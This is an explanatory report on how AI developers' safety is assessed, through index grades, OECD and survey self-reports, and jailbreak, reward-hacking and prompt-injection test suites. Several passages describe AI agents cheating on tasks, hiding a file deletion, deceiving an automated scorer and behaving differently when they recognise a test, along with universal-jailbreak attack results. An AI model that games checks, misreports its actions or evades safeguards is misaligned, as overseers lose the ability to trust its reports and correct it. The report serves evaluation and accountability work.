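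The stable scores at the top are harder to interpret. The panel accused all four American leaders, including Meta, of retreating from promises to pause, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers praised the new version's detailed thresholds, threat models and outside reviews, and these improvements seem to have outweighed the weaker promise. Someone who cares mostly about whether a company would stop could reasonably have lowered the grade. The average doesn't show this trade-off, so the written comments are often more informative than the letter grade.

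### What "far short of emerging global standards" meant

The criticism of companies became stronger between the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 report and the December 2025 headlines. The report concluded that company practices were below the bar set by emerging standards, including the EU AI Code of Practice, and named four missing basics: independent oversight, transparent threat modelling, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. In the press release, Cumming wrote that practices "fall far short of emerging global standards", without naming any, and blamed uneven depth and quality. The headline on Kachwala's Reuters report then left out "emerging".

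The grading sheets for that edition included passages from the EU code and Chinese rules beside the relevant indicators, so reviewers could see the official expectations. The Summer 2026 edition added the California, New York and Illinois laws. The institute says this material is context and reviewers don't have to grade by it. A company's grade in the index therefore doesn't establish whether it complied with the EU code.

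The panel also could not easily judge compliance with the code. Four of the eight companies in that edition had not signed any of it. Signatories send their fullest documents only to the AI Office, so reviewers may have missed relevant evidence. Still, the four missing basics also fairly summarize what SaferAI and the document audits found. A more accurate headline would have been that the companies' published practices were weaker than the EU code and similar texts recommend.

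### Grades for things that no official standard requires

The existential safety domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly call for a strategy on existential risk, but it includes the domain because prominent researchers consider such planning urgent. The EU code covers losing control of current models but doesn't require a plan for controlling future systems smarter than people.

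This choice lowers the grades but doesn't change the ranking, because every company does badly on existential safety. Without that domain, the average of the published letter grades rises from 2.55 to 2.80 for Anthropic and from 1.95 to 2.14 for Google DeepMind. Readers who disagree with the choice can therefore still use the ranking, though by their standards the overall grades are somewhat too harsh.

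Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" that help large companies obtain rules to keep out smaller rivals. He also doesn't believe in artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. In the Winter 2025 report, the institute had said companies could improve by presenting a credible plan for controlling such systems or by making clear that they don't intend to build them. Mensch comes close to the second, yet Mistral got an F. That grade is easier to defend if Mistral's models could become dangerous whatever he calls them than if the company is really aiming for something more modest. The experts and Mensch disagree about where the technology is heading.

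Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the index's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute promoted that statement and lists it among its own work. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader to sign, although a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed.

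The effect on scores is probably small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, going from the worst mark to the best on one of them would add at most 0.43 to the domain score and 0.07 to the overall score. That couldn't change Anthropic's or Mistral's rank, but Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while neither is true of Alibaba, so these two indicators may well have decided which of them came fifth.

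The conflict of interest affects trust in the index more than it affects the grades. The institute also campaigns for AI safety laws, and another indicator tracks whether companies support or oppose such laws. A company may therefore lose marks for opposing a bill it considers badly written. The outside reviewers give some protection against this, since the institute's staff don't assign grades and reviewers can ignore any indicator they find unconvincing. But the staff select both the indicators and the reviewers. The institute could remove most of the problem by dropping the two indicators about its own projects, and it would lose very little information.

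### What the panel cannot see

The institute is fairly open about the weaknesses of its method. Its evidence is mostly public, and it can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official documents are truthful. It often can't tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. It left out how well companies protect their model weights because companies reveal too little about this, and it accepts that the index may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture.

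This difficulty affects the lowest-ranked companies most. The staff found neither reports of retaliation against whistleblowers nor published whistleblowing policies at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers felt there was little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no known incidents. All three companies got an F for governance. The grade is a reasonable judgement of accountability, which requires some visible structure, but it isn't evidence that these companies mistreat staff who speak up.

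The current harms category has the opposite problem, because the most popular products attract the most lawsuits and press coverage. A company with few users will have fewer known incidents even if its model is no safer. The institute warns that test results and documented incidents probably understate the harm, since effects on education or people's independence of thought are hard to measure or trace to one company.

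The grades also depend on the experts' own views. The Summer 2026 panel consisted of six academics and Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. The institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Several have long warned about extreme risks from AI. A panel with more industry engineers or more sceptics of those risks might have given higher grades for existential safety, though Mistral had published no safety framework for any panel to assess. The institute could show how much the choice of reviewers matters by publishing the range of grades in each domain without naming the graders.

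Finally, the grades go out of date quickly. Anthropic's risk assessment grade in the July 2026 index is based on Claude Opus 4.7, although the company had released the newer Fable 5 in June. The evidence for a company can also cover different models within the same edition. For xAI, the risk assessment sheet describes Grok 4.1, while the test suite results are for Grok 4.3.

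## What companies report about themselves

The AI Safety Index is based partly on answers that the companies supplied. In self-reports like these, companies answer questions that someone else wrote, whereas a document audit covers only what they chose to publish. The questions can cover policies and decisions that no public document mentions, and everyone can see which companies declined to answer. However, usually nobody checks whether the answers are true.

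The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the Future of Life Institute have each put their own standard set of questions to many developers. The OECD does this through a reporting framework it runs for the G7, and the institute through a survey it sends to companies for its index.

### What the OECD asks and what it checks

In its 2023 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on their systems. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first round of answers. The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics including risk evaluation, security, incident management, safety research and the benefits of AI for society.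 The pilot version, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), included the question "How does your organization define and/or classify different types of risks". There was no set format or page limit, so a company could answer with one sentence or several pages.

Reporting is voluntary and open to organisations based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers could not have taken part. Reporting is not limited to G7 countries, and organisations from Israel, Denmark and Romania have reported, although the AI Safety Index attributes the absence of Chinese developers to their being based outside the G7.

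According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then confirm only that it is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links, and they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". A company that reports and commits to the code may appear under the programme's brand, but the OECD states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

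The OECD may remove a company from its list if the company knowingly gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. OECD staff don't look for such cases, so they would probably have to rely on a journalist, a court or a former employee to find one.

### What the first reports had in common

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses reports from 20 organisations. The OECD now counts 25 in the first round because a few reports arrived later.

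The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early summary of the first 19 reports, found that every participant described several layers of protection, such as secure test environments, changes to the model and monitoring after release. Many also reported red-teaming and using AI tools to test other AI systems. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

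The answers diverged in four main areas:

- Kinds of risk: large technology firms tended to assess harms to society as a whole, while smaller organisations concentrated on risks in their own sector.
- Audience: companies that serve consumers often published model cards, but those that sell to other businesses mostly gave such information to clients privately, through contracts.
- Training data: some developers of models with downloadable weights documented their data thoroughly, and others disclosed much less.
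- Marks of origin: most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few apart from some large firms used technical tools such as watermarks.

When the OECD (2025) announced these results, it said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence shows only that leading developers report taking such steps.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports and were more critical. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. This was partly because many of the questions covered whether an organisation did something, but not how. On privacy, for example, companies tended to say that they had policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data or a model's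 answers.

The reports are also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Some of the best-resourced developers gave short answers with links to their own policies and model cards. A company can later change those documents without changing its report.

Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. As long as nobody verifies the answers, a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides the same weakness. But if readers can't compare reports, a company with better practices gains little from describing them. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when they checked, and what they found. That would make comparison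 fairer, though it depends on companies paying for audits that the framework doesn't require.

### Who reported and who did not

Only a few of the 24 reports came from frontier developers. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese, mostly large telecoms and technology firms, and seven were American. The rest included a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees and a preparatory school in South Korea. Five of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had reported by late November 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the other fifteen are Chinese and were not eligible. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had advised on the questionnaire's design filled it in.

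The table shows the first-round reports alongside the answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. The page counts come from Bogen and colleagues.

| Developer | Hiroshima report, first round | AI Safety Index survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Not in the index |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Answered |
| Google | 28 pages | Answered |
| Amazon | 23 pages | Not in the index |
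| Anthropic | 10 pages | Answered |
| Meta | None | Answered |
| Z.ai | Not eligible | Answered |
| Mistral | None | No answer |
| xAI | None | No answer |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not eligible | No answer |
| DeepSeek | Not eligible | No answer |

A report's length is a poor guide to its quality. Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index, but its report is shorter than the Korean school's 14-page report. One of the longest reports, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company that marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI.

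The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. It has a simpler form, covers AI agents, and tailors its questions to model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). That should fix part of the comparison problem. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon (OECD, 2026). Mistral and Cohere, which were not among the 24 from 2025, also pledged. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, but they could still report later because the OECD accepts submissions all year.

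The growth in numbers comes largely from companies that use AI or build products on it, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the online clothing shop Zalando. The OECD intended this, since it designed the new version partly for small and medium-sized firms. These companies' reports add little to what outsiders know about frontier models. The OECD has begun to analyse the new reports in a series of articles. *Inside AI risk management* came first, followed by *Governing agentic AI*, which covers how organisations manage AI agents.

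### What companies disclosed only when someone asked

The Future of Life Institute emailed its survey to nine developers on 20 April 2026. The institute says the survey has 35 questions, but its four sections add up to 34: sixteen on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on the use of models inside the company, and nine on safety practices and teams. Most questions are multiple choice with room for comments. Companies may skip questions, and the institute publishes every answer.

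Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

In this survey, OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using its model widely before outside tests ended. "Widely" here means that many teams had access for normal use. Some of the tests may well have started before that. In its next answer, OpenAI wrote that once a model is highly capable at hacking, "internal deployment itself becomes a meaningful surface to consider", because a model inclined to copy itself out or sabotage research might succeed. Tests that finish after wide internal use begins can still protect the public, but they come too late to prevent that kind of harm inside the company.

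OpenAI disclosed that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind cited a passage in its framework under which it "aims" to share relevant information with governments in such a case. Z.ai reported a policy of telling the regulator. California requires summaries of internal risk, which partly fill the gap at OpenAI, but they normally arrive every three months and so can't replace a prompt warning.

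Other answers show how independent the outside testers are. OpenAI named eight organisations that it works with and listed three as having no financial ties to it: the American and British governments' AI testing institutes and METR. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly because it lacked capacity, so the two government institutes were the only testers of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI listed as free of financial ties. Payment doesn't make a tester dishonest, and Google DeepMind stated that its payments never depend on the conclusions. But both companies reported that they have the final say over what their model cards include about outside tests, so readers of those cards see the developer's selection of the results.

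Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous abilities before release. It didn't name the model it meant. The questionnaire listed GLM-4.6 for the company, while the index assessed GLM-5.

### Which answers to believe

Admissions like these are the most credible part of the survey, because a company has little reason to invent an unflattering fact about itself. Favourable answers need more support. The survey asked about five elements of emergency response, including a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours and a full live drill in the past year. Z.ai ticked all five and gave no example. OpenAI ticked none and chose "other", but it described withdrawing an update in 2025 that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Outsiders can check OpenAI's answer but not Z.ai's, even though Z.ai would come out far ahead on a count of ticks.

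Companies' written comments sometimes contradict the survey answers they selected. When asked whether it had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests, Google DeepMind selected the answer that it had made further changes and described them all in the model's documentation. But in its comment, the company said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro that the model card did not mention. It argued that its fuller reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, do contain such details. The changes may have been harmless, but readers of the model card would not have known about them without the survey.

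Companies also apply their own standards when they rate their progress. Google DeepMind was the only one to describe its safety framework as fully implemented, but only to the extent required by "the risks we have detected". The institute's grading sheet lists the framework as still in progress, without an explanation for the difference. The published survey also contains a copying error. OpenAI's answer on whether it released the version it had tested repeats Google DeepMind's text, including the name of Google's model, so OpenAI's real answer is unknown.

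Self-reports are most useful for policies that companies keep private. Meta has not published its full whistleblowing policy, but it stated in the survey that the policy covers concerns about loss of control and protects former employees from retaliation. OpenAI did not tick the option for former employees. Readers can check OpenAI's answer against its public policy, but only Meta's staff can confirm Meta's. A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta enforced a non-criticism agreement against a former employee. That may not breach its whistleblowing policy, which could apply only to reports made through approved channels, but someone deciding whether to speak up would want to know about both the policy and the enforcement.

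The four companies that didn't answer the survey also rank lowest in the index. This is partly because answering earns some credit, but companies with more safety work also have more to report. xAI's failure to reply in 2026 shows that it became less willing to answer, but not that it dropped any practice it had described before. Among the developers eligible for both schemes, Mistral and xAI took part in neither, although Mistral has since pledged a report to the OECD. Self-reporting has therefore added most to what outsiders know about Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already published more about safety than most of their rivals.

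## Tests run on the models

Testers can ask a model for help with a chemical weapon and see what it does, which a company's survey answers about its safeguards don't show. They usually need only ordinary access, so they can score even a developer that publishes nothing and answers no surveys.

### From prompts to a score

Most test suites work in four steps:

1. The testers write or collect prompts, or tasks for an AI agent to carry out.
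2. They run each one on the model, often several times because the same prompt can produce different responses.
3. A judge decides whether each response is acceptable. There may be tens of thousands of responses, so the judge is usually another AI model.
4. The testers turn these decisions into a score, such as the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused.

If a test suite contained only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get full marks. Many suites therefore add harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

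Suppose that testers give two invented models 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 190 (95%) | 170 (85%) |
| Harmless requests answered | 140 (70%) | 196 (98%) |
| Score if both count equally | 82.5% | 91.5% |
| Score if refusals count three times as much | 88.75% | 88.25% |

Model B scores much higher than Model A with equal weights, but Model A scores slightly higher if refusals count three times as much. The ranking changes once refusals make up about 74% of the score. No experiment can determine the right weight, because it depends on how much worse it is to help a poisoner than to turn away a nurse with a question about overdoses.

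The judge's mistakes matter most when a model rarely fails. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful responses out of 1,000, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. The judge flags about 40 responses in total, and three-quarters of them are false alarms. When two models are both very safe, a difference in their measured failure rates can easily come from the judge's errors.

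### AILuminate, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for speed tests of AI hardware. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products. Several evaluator models together judge each system's responses, and the system receives an overall grade and one for each hazard. The grades are partly relative, so a system graded "Very Good", for example, did somewhat better than a reference system that MLCommons chose.

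MLCommons later ran a draft version of a second test on 39 systems to see how well their safeguards held up against jailbreaks. None scored as well under attack as in normal use, a difference MLCommons calls the "Resilience Gap". No system got a grade above "Good" under attack, and all but four dropped at least one grade. MLCommons cautioned that the draft covered only English and single exchanges, and that its evaluators made too many errors for high-stakes decisions. It also withheld the systems' names, so readers can't use the results to compare developers.

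*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combines five existing benchmarks and reports results for 24 named models. The benchmarks cover six categories of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. None of the categories is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control, the main concerns of the EU code and the American state laws. A good HELM Safety score is therefore weak evidence about those severe risks.

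AIR-Bench draws 314 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and covers them with 5,694 prompts. This makes it the closest of the three to a test of practice standards, at least for what a model will and won't answer. But the edition dates from 2024, before the EU code and SB 53, and no set of prompts can test whether a company reports incidents or protects its weights.

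AILuminate and HELM Safety have both continued to develop since launch. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists current work on AI agents and on tests that combine text with images. HELM Safety has reached version 1.17.0 and covers 81 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a page on the HELM component that tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. The lab marks that component as saturated, meaning models now do so well on it that it barely separates them.

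### Two trackers from December 2026

Artificial Analysis, a testing company best known for ranking models by ability and price, launched a Safety Index of 56 models on 1 December (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common attacks. Each model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

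The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where people disagree about the correct answer. This makes the score easier to defend but less useful for checking a model against the EU code, which covers manipulation.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, including any filters the developers have added. It tests open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without separate safety filters. This is fair if the concern is a determined criminal, who would leave the filters out, but it overstates the risk when a business runs an open-weight model behind good filters of its own.

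The other tracker, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, appeared on the same day. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, and testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

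| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, correctly attributes the low cheating rates to OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so the developer alone is a poor predictor of how often a model cheats. The estimates are also rough. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate may be no different from Gemini 4 Neon's. But the gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to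 chance.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards and obtains help with a weapon. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try repeatedly, however, and Faisal reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

In November, Gray Swan held a public competition in which 4,508 people tried to break 26 models. They made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, so the average success rate is probably a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do.

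Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last in the competition, which is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence.

### Two models held and two broke

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested four leading models in July 2026 on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and with cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for "universal" jailbreaks, attacks that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of these areas. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak for many different questions.

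The researchers ran 1,000 attacks that software had assembled at random from known components, and 500 that experts had put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
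| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert attacks on Grok 4.5 and almost half of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal. The estimated cost for Grok fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone, according to the launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

The counts are sounder evidence than the dollar amounts, which estimate what an attacker would spend using FAR.AI's own toolkit. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit because the researchers found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could estimate. They found none in 1,000 random attacks, but the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. They also left out some stronger and more expensive methods. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted these attacks, but a better-equipped attacker might still succeed.

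These results don't conflict with Gray Swan's finding that about 1% to 3% of attempts succeed against OpenAI's newer models, because an attempt can obtain one harmful answer even if the same method wouldn't work on most requests.

FAR.AI argues that the weakest leading model matters most, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. This argument is convincing for attackers who need only information. An industry average would hide the weakest model's result. The July results are somewhat dated because Google and xAI have both released newer models.

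### Which developers report results on shared suites

Developers run many of their own safety tests but seldom report results that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, checked seven models, most from late 2025, against nine well-known capability benchmarks and nine for safety and responsible AI.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Safety and responsibility benchmarks reported, of 9 |
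|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |

Together, the developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 possible safety and responsibility results. Google and DeepSeek reported most of the capability results and none of the safety and responsibility results. xAI reported no results of either kind.

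Stanford HAI notes that an empty cell doesn't mean a developer ignores safety, since companies also test in-house. Some may have good reasons to skip these suites, one of which dates from 2021. But a developer that uses only its own tests can choose ones its model does well on.

Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Outside trackers now fill part of the gap, because they can publish comparable scores even when developers don't.

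### When suites rank the same model differently

Researchers at Fudan University and three other institutions tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro and six other models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026). *A Safety Report* ranks GPT-5.2 first on standard safety benchmarks for language models, with an average safe rate of 91.59%, and Gemini 3 Pro second, with 88.06%. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ranked Gemini 3 Pro ninth on its Risk Index. The index averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

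The rankings differ partly because they cover different models. The Fudan team tested no Claude models, and a model that places ninth in one ranking can place no lower than seventh in a ranking of seven. The tests also differ. One CAIS test, for instance, covers requests about virology, and a model that refuses ordinary harmful requests may still give too much help with these.

In July 2026, the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a cybersecurity company, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a security score of 78.47, below Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (81.13) and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra (83.68). The same month, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. That result makes GPT-5.5 look much stronger than its F5 score does, but FAR.AI didn't test the other two models, so it doesn't show how the three rank. GPT-5.5's F5 score had also just risen by 13 points. The rise could come from better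 safeguards or from a change in the attacks, and readers need to know which to compare scores over time.

One tester's rankings can reverse from one hazard to another. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, but they trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models on reward hacking. Prompt injection is probably the more important hazard for a company choosing an agent to read its email, while both matter for a company that lets an agent manage its servers.

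Companies at the top and bottom rank more consistently across tests than those in the middle. Anthropic's models were at or near the top in F5's, FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's results, and xAI's did badly on both FAR.AI's test and Gray Swan's reward-hacking test. At least for companies in the middle, the scores given to the AI Safety Index's panel as evidence of current harms can therefore depend a good deal on which test suite the institute's staff picked.

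### Safety or general ability

A more capable model may score better on a safety suite without being more inclined to behave safely, for example because it is better at recognising a harmful request in unusual wording. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, cites meta-analyses in which scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. If that holds for a given suite, a developer could present gains in capability as gains in safety.

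An average score across the nine benchmarks that Stanford HAI used would mean very little, because a higher score means different things on different benchmarks. SimpleQA measures whether a model answers factual questions correctly, so models that know more tend to score higher. Cybench measures skill at hacking challenges, and WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A higher score on either of those two indicates greater potential danger.

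Other evidence suggests that ability alone doesn't make a model safe. Giskard, another company that sells AI testing, added reasoning models to its suite in December 2025. Its *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) reports that better reasoning didn't necessarily bring better security, safety or robustness. FAR.AI compared Grok 4.5 with the older Grok 4.3. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better or worse in the other four areas and had more universal jailbreaks overall in the random tests.

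The gap among the four models FAR.AI tested also seems too large for capability to explain. All four were their developers' leading products, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them and none in the others. Capability probably distorts scores seriously on suites that test knowledge or simple refusals, and less on tests of resistance to attack. Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores against its intelligence scores, so readers can at least compare models of similar capability.

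### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can tell the two apart, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one item from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test item as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

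That study shows that models can recognise many tests, but not that they change their behaviour as a result. Anthropic noted a tendency toward evaluation awareness in its own safety audit of Claude Opus 4.5, according to CAIS. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) lists newer harms that make it hard to design lasting tests, including models altering their behaviour when they sense an evaluation.

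A model's ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem for some tests than for others. If a model refuses a request for a nerve agent because the request looks like a test, it will probably also refuse a real attacker who uses the same words. Tests of cheating are more vulnerable because they present an apparently ordinary task, and a model that suspects a test might behave well but cheat in real use. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is therefore more open to this doubt than GPT-5.6 Sol's result on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, prevents developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from noticing that a scenario looks artificial.

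Models can also cheat on the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported cheating by all five frontier models it had evaluated in July 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Faisal recounts that in the same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. A developer or regulator who saw only the final score of such a run might credit the agents with skills they hadn't shown.

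### Why no suite has an agreed pass mark

A pass mark would have to show whether a model's risk is acceptable, and a score lacks most of the information needed to decide that. A 2% failure rate might be tolerable for insults but not for biological weapons, and the number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. SaferAI found that companies' frameworks do not state how much risk they would accept, so nobody can calculate the score a model would need to stay within that limit.

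Safety expectations also vary with how a model is used. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* contrasts healthcare, where safety may mean accurate diagnosis and patient privacy, with education, where it may mean protecting minors. The paper also notes differences between European and American law. A single pass mark for all uses would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

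Tests also become outdated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Every model could soon pass a fixed mark, but a harder replacement would make old and new scores impossible to compare.

The organisations that run test suites leave others to decide how to act on the results. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes how organisations can use its results to set their own targets for resilience. Cisco suggests that companies manually review any model whose results differ by more than 15 percentage points between test conditions, but does not treat that figure as a limit. One company, xAI, has chosen to use its score on an honesty test as a release rule.

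China's standard sets pass marks, but each provider builds its own question bank, so two providers can pass with tests of different difficulty. The EU code sets no pass mark and relies on the regulator to judge each developer's evidence.

### FAR.AI's proposed minimum

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which accompanies the leaderboard, sets a minimum based on what other developers already do, without trying to decide how much safety is enough. It requires a frontier model to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a defined set of widely accessible attacks. No known or easily discovered attack of these kinds should reliably get usable help from the model with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack. Outsiders can test whether a model meets this requirement.

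The reasoning resembles SaferAI's peer ceiling. If several developers already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks, another developer can't easily argue that stopping them is impossible. A model that fails is less secure than current methods allow. Other attacks may still work on a model that passes, and the standard doesn't cover harms such as manipulation or a model escaping control.

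It is less clear how easily a developer could comply. Timm and colleagues write that developers can meet the standard "simply by implementing" known defences. According to the launch announcement, the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of steady investment. Both can be true for a company as rich as Google, but a smaller developer may struggle to turn a public description of a defence into a working system.

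The terms "reasonable" and "readily discoverable" are also open to dispute. Under the 75% threshold in FAR.AI's tests, an attack that worked on 70% of requests would not count as universal. The leaderboard's main figures don't count refusals of harmless requests, so a developer could improve its position by blocking legitimate chemistry and security questions. A version for regulators would also need a limit on such refusals.

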